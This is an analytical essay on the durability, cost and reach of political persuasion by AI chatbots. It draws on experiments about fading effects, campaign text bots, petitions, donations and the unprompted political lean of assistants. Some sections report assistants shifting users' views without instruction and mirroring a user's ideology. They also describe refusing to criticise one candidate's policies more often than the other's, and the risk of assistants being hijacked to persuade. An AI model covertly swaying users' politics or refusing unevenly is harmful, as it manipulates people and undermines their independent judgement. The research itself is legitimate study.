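This reasoning combines results from different studies. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o in the winter of 2024–25, and the ten-month figure comes from longer conversations with newer models about ten policies that elite debaters had picked. Hackenburg and colleagues report no one-month measurement for the second group, which may simply have retained more of the effect from the start. But research that measured the same people more than once supports the pattern. According to Baum and colleagues, a 2018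 study of newspaper opinion articles found that the effect fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. If it had kept halving every ten days, an eighth would have been left after thirty.

Several curves fit both 40% left at one month and 14% at ten, but they imply different effects later. In the first row of the next table, the effect drops quickly in the first month and then loses 11% of what is left every month. In the second row, the effect loses about 27% of what is left each time the elapsed time doubles, so fading keeps slowing down. In the third, 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest disappears quickly.

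| Assumed course of fading | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss after the first month | 40% | 32% | 14% | 4% |
| Loss that keeps slowing | 40% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| A permanent remainder | 40% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

The measurements can't distinguish between the three curves. A follow-up at three months would help, because the differences between the curves are then largest relative to what an experiment can detect. For an initial effect of 12.9 points, they predict that 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1 points would remain. Which curve is right matters little for a single conversation, since even the highest curve leaves less than 2 points after twenty months, but it matters a great deal for someone who has many conversations.

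### People who do not come back

Follow-up surveys miss participants who don't respond. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 34% of participants were missing after five weeks. In the 2026 opinion studies, about 31% were missing, leaving 2,782 people. Baum and colleagues, who used a different survey company, lost between 39% and 61% of their participants within one or two weeks.

Dropout can distort retention even if its rate is the same in every group. People who return may be more interested in politics or may have enjoyed the conversation more, and the message may have lasted longer in them. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that nobody who stayed away kept any of the effect, Chen and colleagues' 0.206 scale points become 0.135 across all participants (37% of the original effect), and the 2026 result falls from 1.9 to 1.3 points. These are lower limits, and the true values are probably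 closer to the published figures.

Uneven dropout is a more serious problem, because it undoes the random assignment. If a persuasive film annoyed some viewers enough that they didn't return, the answers of those who did would overstate its effect. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 36% of those who saw the film were missing later, compared with 32% of the control group and 35% of those who talked to the chatbot. Even if the extra people missing from the film group would all have answered a full scale point lower than the rest, the film's lasting effect would still be about 0.14 scale points, down from 0.196. The groups that returned were also similar in age, sex, ideology and earlier views on immigration.

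Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in return rates between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human. They also reweighted the returning participants and calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the comparison, and the AI remained ahead in both checks. They recalculated the immediate effects using only the conversations they had followed up, so the 12.9 and the 1.9 describe the same people. Chen and colleagues' figures require dividing the later effect among those who returned by the immediate effect among all participants, which is less reliable.

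### Whether participants were only being polite

A lasting effect is evidence against the suspicion that participants in survey experiments give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who moves a slider to be helpful has little reason to remember that answer and repeat it ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about their own results, and it also applies to people who answered carelessly.

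The argument shows that some of the change was real, but not how much. The 11 points that disappeared could be real persuasion that wore off, politeness that ended with the survey, or both. If 4 of the original 12.9 points were politeness, the true immediate effect was 8.9 points, and 21% of it lasted, not 14%. Politeness would therefore make the persuasion look larger and shorter-lived than it was.

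Participants' wish to please is less likely to distort the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human, so that wish should have been about equally strong in both groups. It could hardly explain why the AI was still ahead months later.

### What repetition would do

Most people who use chatbots use them again, so a small effect could grow if some of it remained after each conversation and the next one added to it. How much it grew would depend on which fading curve is right.

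Suppose a conversation moves opinion by an amount *e*, a share *r* of any effect survives each month, and a person has one equally persuasive conversation a month. Right after the second conversation, the total is *e* + *re*. After the third it is *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*. Each older conversation contributes less, and the sum approaches a ceiling:

*ceiling = e / (1 − r)*

With *e* = 10 points and *r* = 0.4, the ceiling is 16.7 points, and three conversations already reach 15.6. Near the ceiling, the effect falls to about 6.7 points before each new conversation. A campaign that talked to someone every month for a year, ending on the eve of the vote, would have about 1.7 times the effect of one that talked to them only once, on that last day.

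If 14% of each effect is permanent, the calculated total has no upper limit. Each conversation adds 1.4 permanent points, while the temporary part levels off at about 12 points. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Monthly conversations | 40% survives each month | 14% is permanent, the rest fades fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 |

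The right-hand column is a calculation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the twenty-fourth conversation on a subject is as persuasive as the first. That is hard to believe if chatbots persuade mainly by telling people things they haven't heard. If each conversation's permanent effect were half that of the one before, the total would never exceed 2.8 points. The scale also ends at 100, and a person who hears one side every month will probably hear the other side too. The effect can keep building only if part of it is permanent and the persuader keeps finding new things to say.

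Chen and colleagues tested a single conversation, but they think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive with repeated use, as users come to trust them and form one-sided attachments to them. Trust could grow while the supply of new facts runs out, and no result described so far shows which would have the larger effect.

### Repeated doses of partisan news

The closest experimental test of accumulation concerns partisan news. Observational studies find that audiences of partisan outlets change their attitudes and votes over the years, but Baum and colleagues point out that these studies often can't separate the effect of watching from people's choice of what to watch. Experiments with repeated exposure have found little build-up. In an experiment by Levendusky, a second exposure to like-minded news made attitudes more extreme, but by less than the first had. Repetition seemed to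 add nothing in another experiment, by Lecheler and de Vreese.

For their own test in November 2017, Baum and colleagues surveyed Americans three times, a week apart, about legalising marijuana. In each of the first two surveys, participants read a Fox News article against legalisation, an MSNBC article in favour of it, or an article about grocery shopping. The researchers assigned articles at random to some participants and let others choose. Of the 7,393 people who began, 4,526 completed the third survey.

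A single article could have a lasting effect. People who read the Fox article in the first week were 0.139 standard deviations more conservative on marijuana immediately afterwards and 0.217 two weeks later. The apparent growth is probably noise, since the intervals overlap widely. Baum and colleagues report that recent research has mostly failed to confirm an old theory that persuasion can strengthen with time. The MSNBC article had no measurable effect at any point.

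Two follow-up experiments in 2021, on breaking up large technology companies, had equally uneven results. People who watched an MSNBC video wanted to break up 0.485 more companies, out of a list of nine, than the control group did. A week later the difference was 0.229, about half as large. A Fox text on the same subject had a clear effect at first and almost none after a week. These experiments show that a few minutes of partisan news can change opinion for a week or more, but they are too imprecise to show how much of the effect usually survives.

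These studies provide even less evidence on whether effects add up. Only 1,194 people in the marijuana experiment received randomly assigned articles both times. With three possible articles each time, there were nine combinations, none with more than 148 people. Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that two articles had a larger effect than one. Their interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of one, which is compatible with a strong build-up, no build-up or a large reversal.

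They then calculated that, if the second article were as persuasive as the first and the first article's effect did not fade, an experiment with all nine combinations would need 33,083 people to show that two Fox articles did more than one. Cutting the design to three groups would reduce that to 11,028. They think it more plausible that a second article adds less than the first, which would raise these numbers. They conclude that experiments cannot realistically settle whether the effects of partisan media accumulate.

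That conclusion depends on the weak effect of a single article, and AI conversations have stronger effects. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect. A conversation that moves opinion by 9 points, or about 0.36 standard deviations, is 2.6 times as persuasive as the Fox article, so the same test needs about a seventh as many people. But if only 40% of the first conversation's effect is left when the second takes place, the gap between people who have had two conversations and people who have had one is only 40% of a single conversation's effect. Detecting that smaller gap takes about six times as many participants, so an experiment with three groups would need roughly 10,000 people. For comparison, the British experiments of 2025 collected almost 77,000 responses.

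Even that experiment would not answer the more important question of whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, because after two or three conversations the two assumptions in the last table predict almost the same result. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects, and a long wait would make such a test much more informative. Researchers could give some people one conversation and others six, a month apart, and question both groups ten months after the last one. If 14% of each 10-point effect is permanent and every conversation works equally well, the second group should be 7 points ahead. If each effect fades at a constant 40% a month, the two groups should be the same. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to detect a 7-point gap, as long as enough of them come back.

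## From survey participants to voters: reach, cost and behaviour

Outside a paid survey, a campaign has to pay to get people's attention before it can change their minds. Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, it would cost $48 to $74 to gain one lasting supporter through a chatbot and $100 through advertisements. But these estimates rest on the assumption that the chatbot's whole survey effect would survive in ordinary life, while only 1% of the advertisements' would.

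### The price of one persuaded voter

To get each figure, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching that person adds a supporter. They took the chance from their immigration experiment, in which the chatbot and the teacher's film each had an effect on support of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. (Their tables put the effect on in-state fees closer to 7 points, which would lower all the costs in the same proportion.)

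They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot:

1. Advertisements on Meta's platforms invited people to chat for nothing. The campaign cost $199.74, reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. Adding about $0.05 of computing per conversation brings the cost to $3.68 each.
2. A second Meta campaign offered a $1 gift card. It cost $96.35 for advertisements and $168 for cards, and produced 102 conversations at $2.64 each.
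3. On Prolific, payment, fees and computing came to about $2.39 per conversation.

If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting supporter, these methods cost $74, $53 and $48 per supporter. The $53 is a low estimate because it counts people who wrote only one message. Counting only the 73 people who wrote two or more raises the cost to about $73, roughly the same as for the unpaid campaign.

For the advertisement, Chen and colleagues used the price of YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. Political practitioners told them that these cost about $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. If the advertisement worked as well on YouTube as in the survey, it would gain one supporter for every 20 views, at a cost of $1. They assumed that it would have only 1% of that effect, gaining one supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

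### How much of a survey effect survives

To estimate this survey-to-field discount, Chen and colleagues wrote to 17 academics and campaign practitioners, 12 of whom replied. The researchers described a video that had moved support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day later if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% figure because real campaigns often have minimal persuasive effects and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive messages are.

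The table recalculates the costs under each answer, applying the same discount to advertisements and conversations.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chat, recruited on Prolific | Chat, unpaid Meta campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.67 | $80 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |

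The published comparison is between the advertisement in the top row and the chats in the bottom row. Within any single row, a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an advertisement view. The two were about equally persuasive in the survey, so the advertisement is cheaper by the same factor.

Applying the same discount to advertisements and chatbot conversations probably discounts the chatbot too much. Part of the discount for advertisements allows for people who look away while the video plays, whereas someone who types replies is giving the chatbot at least some attention. The cost per conversation also already includes the money spent on people who ignored the invitation. But there are still reasons to discount conversations. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants did, and in the paid Meta campaign 59%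 of those who opened a chat wrote nothing. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's bot would.

The chatbot's lead over advertising is fragile even without knowing exactly how much to discount its effect. If 14% of the advertisement's effect survives, a persuaded viewer costs $7, and a $2.39 conversation would need a lasting effect of about 33 percentage points to match that. The price of advertising matters just as much. According to Google, non-skippable advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, a persuaded viewer costs between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect survives.

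The experts' discount may also count some fading twice. The experts estimated how much of an effect would remain after a day, and Chen and colleagues applied that estimate to an effect that had already faded for five weeks. Double counting would make the advertisement look slightly more expensive than it is.

Chen and colleagues call their calculation a bounding exercise, and it is most useful as one. If the discount and the price of advertising are both set to disfavour human campaigning, AI is a quarter to a half cheaper. Under moderate assumptions, AI is far more expensive. The version published in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* seems to keep the same reasoning. Hedrih reports that it puts AI at $48 to $75, against $100 for human campaigning, and also concludes that advertising is easier to scale up.

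In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, newer chatbots raised support for in-state fees 1.5 times as much as a short video did. If that lead lasted, the cost per supporter gained by chatbot would fall to between $32 and $49, still several times the $7 for advertising. But it may not last, since in the British experiments a conversation's advantage over a written message had mostly disappeared after a month.

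All these prices are for one more person who supports a policy. A vote for a candidate would cost more. In the American presidential experiment, each bot shifted stated votes for Harris by about 1.5 percentage points. If a third of that shift remained a month later, as it did for preferences, conversations at $2.39 each would cost nearly $500 per vote, with no discount applied. The cost per vote of a presidential advertisement can't be calculated sensibly, because its effect on vote intention is too close to zero.

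### Why exposure matters more than persuasiveness

Low-cost persuasion is of little use to a campaign if it can reach too few people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would yield about 5,500 supporters at the full survey effect. According to YouTube, a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. That would yield 21,000 supporters even at 1% of the survey effect, and almost 300,000 at 14%.

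Chen and colleagues also imagined showing their paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults, about half the adults in the country. At the response rate they observed, that would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages each, and 57,000 supporters. Discounting the number of supporters to 14% of that figure would leave about 8,000. They consider the response rate optimistic, since people tend to respond more to a university than to other organisations.

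These numbers fit Ben Tappin's argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that audiences differ in size far more than messages differ in strength. YouTube's monthly reach is about 380 times the number of Americans on Prolific. In the British experiments, which Tappin worked on, the best combination of model, prompt and training was only 1.7 times as persuasive as the average. AI was less than three times as persuasive as untrained people.

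The argument has limits. Reach multiplies a message's effect, so it barely helps when that effect is close to zero, as with a late leaflet in a presidential race. Since AI moved opinion on British policies about nine times as far as preferences between Harris and Trump, a campaign might gain as much by choosing its subject well as by reaching nine times as many people. Reach and persuasiveness are also connected in a conversation, because a chatbot that people enjoy will keep more of them talking for longer.

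*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, extends the argument to AI-generated content in general. It predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, however much of it AI produces, and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult. These are forecasts, but the first campaigns to use chatbots have had trouble getting replies.

### Campaign chatbots in 2026

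Some candidates in the 2026 US midterms are using language models to hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and the bot uses only that material. The bot texts each voter on a list, and voters choose whether to answer. One vendor, Convos.ai, also scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign).

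Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people exchanged messages with his bot. That is roughly one conversation per 85 texts for Vector and one per 60 for Parsi, about the same rate as for the paid invitation on Meta.

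The next table shows these rates multiplied by two effects measured in surveys, 12.9 points for British policies and 1.4 points for the American presidential race, both on a 0–100 scale. The results are the average immediate change across everyone the campaign contacted, assuming the whole survey effect carries over to the campaign.

| Campaign | Share who conversed | If the effect is 12.9 points | If the effect is 1.4 points |
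|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, texts | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Parsi campaign, texts | 1.7% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Chen and colleagues, paid Meta campaign | 1.2% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Chen and colleagues, unpaid Meta campaign | 0.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A conversation that moves opinion by 13 points therefore moves the average person on the list by about a fifth of a point. Vector's reply rate per person may be higher, because some voters may have received several of its 3 million texts. If each voter received three, 3.5% of voters replied, and the average change would still be less than half a point.

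Parsi is less well known than a presidential candidate, so the Canadian and Polish results may be a better guide to his race. Each bot there moved stated votes by 3 to 5 percentage points, or 12 to 20 votes for every 400 conversations.

The survey effects probably overstate how much these bots persuade people in a conversation. AI's advantage in the British experiments seems to have come from supplying many facts quickly, but campaign bots work from a limited set of approved documents. Some also reply with a delay, partly because Vector has a second bot check each answer. Vector also says it trained its bot in deep canvassing, which worked worse for the chatbots in the 2025 British experiments than a plain instruction to persuade.

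Some of these conversations, however, are much longer than any in the experiments. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of those who reply keep talking for at least an hour. He told CBS News about a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, described coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. An experiment with a median conversation of 14 minutes can't show how an hour-long one affects someone's vote. But at Vector's reply rate, at most about one in 400 texts leads to a conversation that long.

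The bots may be more useful for finding out what voters think than for persuading them. Campaigns receive transcripts and scores, and Parsi telephoned people the system had rated as strongly opposed to him. The organisation behind the 2008 Oregon mailer needed a survey to find persuadable voters, and few people answer surveys. Few reply to text messages either, but a text conversation costs less than a canvasser's visit and can gather much more detail than a questionnaire.

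The reply counts come from the firms and campaigns, which have an interest in making the bots look popular, and the counts measure engagement rather than persuasion. Measuring persuasion would require a random comparison group, and the choice of design would matter. If one voter in 60 replies, and the conversation moves votes among those who reply by 4.5 percentage points, the effect across the whole list is 0.075 points. A campaign that randomly withheld texts from half its list would need about 7 million people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that effect.

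If the bot instead waited for a reply and then randomly either tried to persuade the voter or discussed something neutral, about 2,000 voters in each group who answered a later survey would be enough. Kalla and Broockman used this design with human canvassers in 2016, and Vector has already had many times the number of conversations needed.

### People who start the conversation themselves

People start most conversations with chatbots without being invited. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

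Voluntary use removes the main expense in Chen and colleagues' calculation. Of the $2.39 they would pay for a conversation on Prolific, about 5 cents covers computing and nearly all the rest goes to recruiting the participant. For a company whose users start conversations on their own, each conversation costs about as much as one view of a YouTube advertisement. At the full survey effect, each supporter gained would cost $1. Newer models that write longer answers may cost more to run, but the saving on recruitment would still be much larger.

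Only the company that runs an assistant, or someone who gained control of it, could persuade people so cheaply. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that when both sides of a contest have access to the best models, influence could pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models argue for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* raises the possibility that malicious actors could take over assistants that people rely on for election advice.

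Neither study tested an assistant altered in this way, so the survey effects may not apply to it. A person who asks how to register to vote hasn't agreed to discuss immigration for 14 minutes, and might stop using an assistant that kept raising the subject. But they might also trust it more than a stranger's bot, because they chose it and use it for other things.

### Signing petitions

The cost of changing someone's opinion also doesn't fully predict the cost of changing what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could move people to act, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 talked to participants for roughly seven minutes on average about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, animal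 welfare and child poverty. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who said yes had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

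| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition (percentage points) | +12.8 | +19.7 |
| Chose the petition's sponsor over another charity for a donation (percentage points) | +11.3 | +6.1 |
| Share of a cash bonus given to the sponsor (percentage points of the bonus) | +4.9 | not tested |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | not tested |

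All of these differences are statistically significant, but the effect on clicking is no longer significant without the child poverty petition. The effects on signing are as large as many found for face-to-face canvassing or direct messages, although those studies vary widely. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers could have stopped before giving their names, so politeness is a less convincing explanation for signing than for survey answers given on a slider. But participants were paid to take part, and signing took very little time.

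Chatbots that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between a chatbot's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. They conclude that studies measuring only attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

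These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 with 15 conditions, and from −0.6 to 0.8 with eight. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

The results on facts, the main source of AI's effect on opinions, make a stronger case that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, chatbots with the information prompt moved support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for those with other prompts, but produced no more signatures (12 percentage points against 13). In the second, the same prompt was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for signatures. The most effective strategy for signatures let the model combine all the others,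 such as stirring emotions, making a concrete plan to act, or asking for a small commitment and then a larger one. But even the worst produced two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best.

The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. A check suggested that the smaller change in supporters' opinions was not simply due to their having no room left to move on the scale.

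Human campaigns, too, raise turnout more reliably than they change votes. If AI helps campaigns mainly by getting their supporters to vote, opinion surveys will miss much of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way is getting people to engage, since the choice of technique made little difference.

### Giving money

In the last of their experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. A control group discussed something non-political. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the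 charity.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group, or about 21 pence. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group. The interval for the difference between the AI and the canvassers is 11.3 to 18.1 points, so the AI's lead is well established in this setting. That lead came mostly from larger gifts. People who talked to the AI were only 6 points more likely to give anything than those who talked to a canvasser, but among people who gave, the AI group gave 12.9 points more of the bonus.

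The canvassers' past campaigns raised an average of about £36 per donor, from people's own money. In the experiment, the canvassers typed their appeals, and participants could give at most £1, from a bonus they had only just received. The test therefore can't show whether the AI or the canvassers would obtain more large gifts. The AI's effect also varied with the cause, since in the petition experiment it raised donations to the sponsoring organisations by 4.9 percentage points of the bonus, less than a quarter of its effect for Save the Children.

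The effects on giving were no longer detectable four and a half months later. This matters less for a charity than it would for a party, because the charity keeps the money people have already donated, and a petition signature counts even if the signer later loses interest. But people cannot vote during the chat, so a campaign would have to talk to them shortly before they vote. In partisan races, human contact at that stage has had no measurable effect on their choice.

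## Whether such effects could shift the preferences of a whole population

AI could change a population's preferences in two ways. Rival campaigns could use it against each other, but each would have to find people willing to talk to it, and their effects would partly cancel. Or one popular assistant, or a few that favour the same side, could influence people through the everyday answers they already seek, with no organised opponent.

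The near-zero effect of campaign contact is a good guide to the influence of rival campaigns. Kalla and Broockman measured it in contests between two organised sides, among voters who could choose by party label and had already heard most of the arguments. It is a much weaker guide to the influence of everyday assistants, because people often ask them about unfamiliar subjects, many of which nobody is campaigning on.

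### Rival campaigns

Suppose two opposing campaigns each reach 10% of voters with equally persuasive chatbots, which move those voters by 5 points on a 0–100 scale. Each campaign shifts the average by half a point, and the two shifts cancel. If one campaign reaches 12% of voters instead, the average moves a tenth of a point in its favor. Doubling the persuasiveness of both chatbots would double that shift to a fifth of a point, so better AI on both sides magnifies an existing imbalance.

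AI could also create an imbalance if one side has a better model. In the November 2025 tests on American policies, the most and least persuasive models differed in effect by about 7 percentage points. If two opposing campaigns used these models and each reached 10% of voters, the side with the better model would gain about 0.7 percentage points immediately after the conversations. That could decide a close referendum, but the gain would shrink within weeks, and the other side could switch to the better model.

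### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

An assistant's answers can favour one side even though most users haven't asked it to argue with them and most companies say they don't want it to take sides. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 language models 100 times each to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. The models also refused to describe the drawbacks of Biden's policies 36% of the time and those of Trump's 17% of the time.

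Potter and colleagues had 695 registered American voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The instructions didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. A control group of 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts on political questions instead. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Compared with the control group, participants gave Biden 1.7 points more after talking to Claude, 1.5 more after Llama and 2.3 more after GPT-4, each with a standard error of about 0.7.

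These effects are about as large as the 1.4-point shift that Lin and colleagues' bots, instructed to persuade, produced in American voters a few months later. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different candidates, control groups and models. Still, an instruction to persuade may add little when voters already know both candidates well.

Potter and colleagues calculated that Biden's margin among their participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. They counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. About 24% of the neutral participants moved to Biden's side, but the average across all participants rose only from 50.8 to 52.4. The researchers also did not subtract the control group's change from the growth in the margin.

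Models with a stronger lean did not clearly have larger effects. GPT-4 gave the least pro-Biden answers and had the largest estimated effect, though the three models' estimates are too close to rank. Some Trump supporters reacted against answers they found obviously left-wing and became firmer in their choice, while others said they had moved because the AI seemed fair. The 32 Trump supporters who held firm or became firmer viewed AI less favourably afterwards, but only two of the 58 who moved away from Trump did. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, an assistant will keep the users it persuades and lose the rest.

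Opinions on less familiar subjects move more easily. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, one experiment had people read about historical events that few Americans know well, either in Wikipedia entries or in summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers used a neutral prompt for some summaries and asked for a liberal or conservative slant in others. They avoided events such as the September 11 attacks because they expected a short text to change few minds about them. Yale University's announcement of the results, *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), reports that even summaries not meant to persuade shifted readers' social and political opinions.

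An assistant can also influence people while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions changed both what participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In a similar study described in The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026), researchers made the suggestions lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on fracking and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants' views shifted with the suggestions on all four subjects. Telling them about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect.

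In a University of Washington experiment, participants talked to chatbots that the researchers had made partisan, and their decisions moved towards the chatbot's politics. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that about half of those who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but it influenced them as much as the rest. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Jillian Fisher, one of the researchers, told GeekWire (*AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*) that the same influence might also help bridge political divides.

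Chatbots also influence people outside politics without being instructed to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries made reviews sound more positive. This is a relative increase, so it can't be converted into points of opinion change.

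### Whether assistants lean the same way

A lean matters for a whole population only if it doesn't average out across assistants and users. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt and colleagues, provides the best evidence on assistants from different companies. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked for about 10 minutes with one of six models, made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. The assistants had no instruction to persuade.

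On American political questions, the average participant's rating changed by 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The 0.94 figure counts movement in both directions and includes the ordinary variation when people answer the same question twice, so the net change in average opinion was smaller. Hewitt and colleagues call the effects "strikingly similar" across the six models. If they are right, competition between AI companies won't cancel out a shift in opinion, because users of rival products will move the same way. However, the test could have missed moderate differences between models, since each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people.

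People who learn the same facts may reach similar conclusions, whoever tells them, so a shared shift in opinion isn't necessarily a bias. The assistants tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Conversations about travel had no such effect. Hewitt and colleagues take the match as a sign that the influence is broadly beneficial, but they warn that the assistants may change minds by a different process. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, while the assistants left it almost unchanged (+0.03).

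An assistant that looks neutral overall can still push opinion on particular subjects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models appeared moderate because their strongly partisan positions on different topics offset each other. People who talked with a model in the same study shifted towards its position by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and the shift was no smaller among those who followed the news or knew the technology.

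Other research suggests that assistants adapt to whoever is asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) reworded political questions using terms that one side or the other prefers. The rewording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for closed models. Models also moved towards a user's stated ideology. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* describes a similar pattern in Brazil.

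If such mirroring moved left-leaning users 3 points left and an equal number of right-leaning users 3 points right, average opinion would not change, but the gap between the groups would grow by 6 points. But models may not mirror both sides equally. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found models more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones across several model families. If left-leaning users still moved 3 points left but right-leaning users moved only 2 points right, average opinion would shift half a point left.

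Training can change which way a model leans politically. In the same paper, adapting models on different political material substantially altered which users they were receptive to. Potter and colleagues found that models leaned more strongly towards Biden after post-training than before it. A company's choices therefore help determine which way its assistant leans, and an update can reverse that lean.

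### Years of partisan television

No experiment has followed people through years of conversations with an assistant that favours one political side. Partisan television is a similar case, because it reaches the same people repeatedly and favours the same side. Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, and American cable companies added it at different times in different towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and estimated that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. This implies that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured.

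Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used the fact that people watch channels with lower numbers slightly more. They estimated that an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week raised a viewer's likelihood of voting Republican by 0.3 percentage points. Their model implies that without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been about 0.5 points lower in 2000 and more than 6 points lower in 2008. The 2000 figure agrees with DellaVigna and Kaplan's, but the 2008 figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

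Both estimates are far above the near-zero effect of a leaflet or canvasser late in a campaign, even though viewers also saw other news and other campaigns. Sustained, one-sided exposure can therefore move enough votes to decide elections. Neither study shows that the channel permanently changed the preferences of people who stopped watching.

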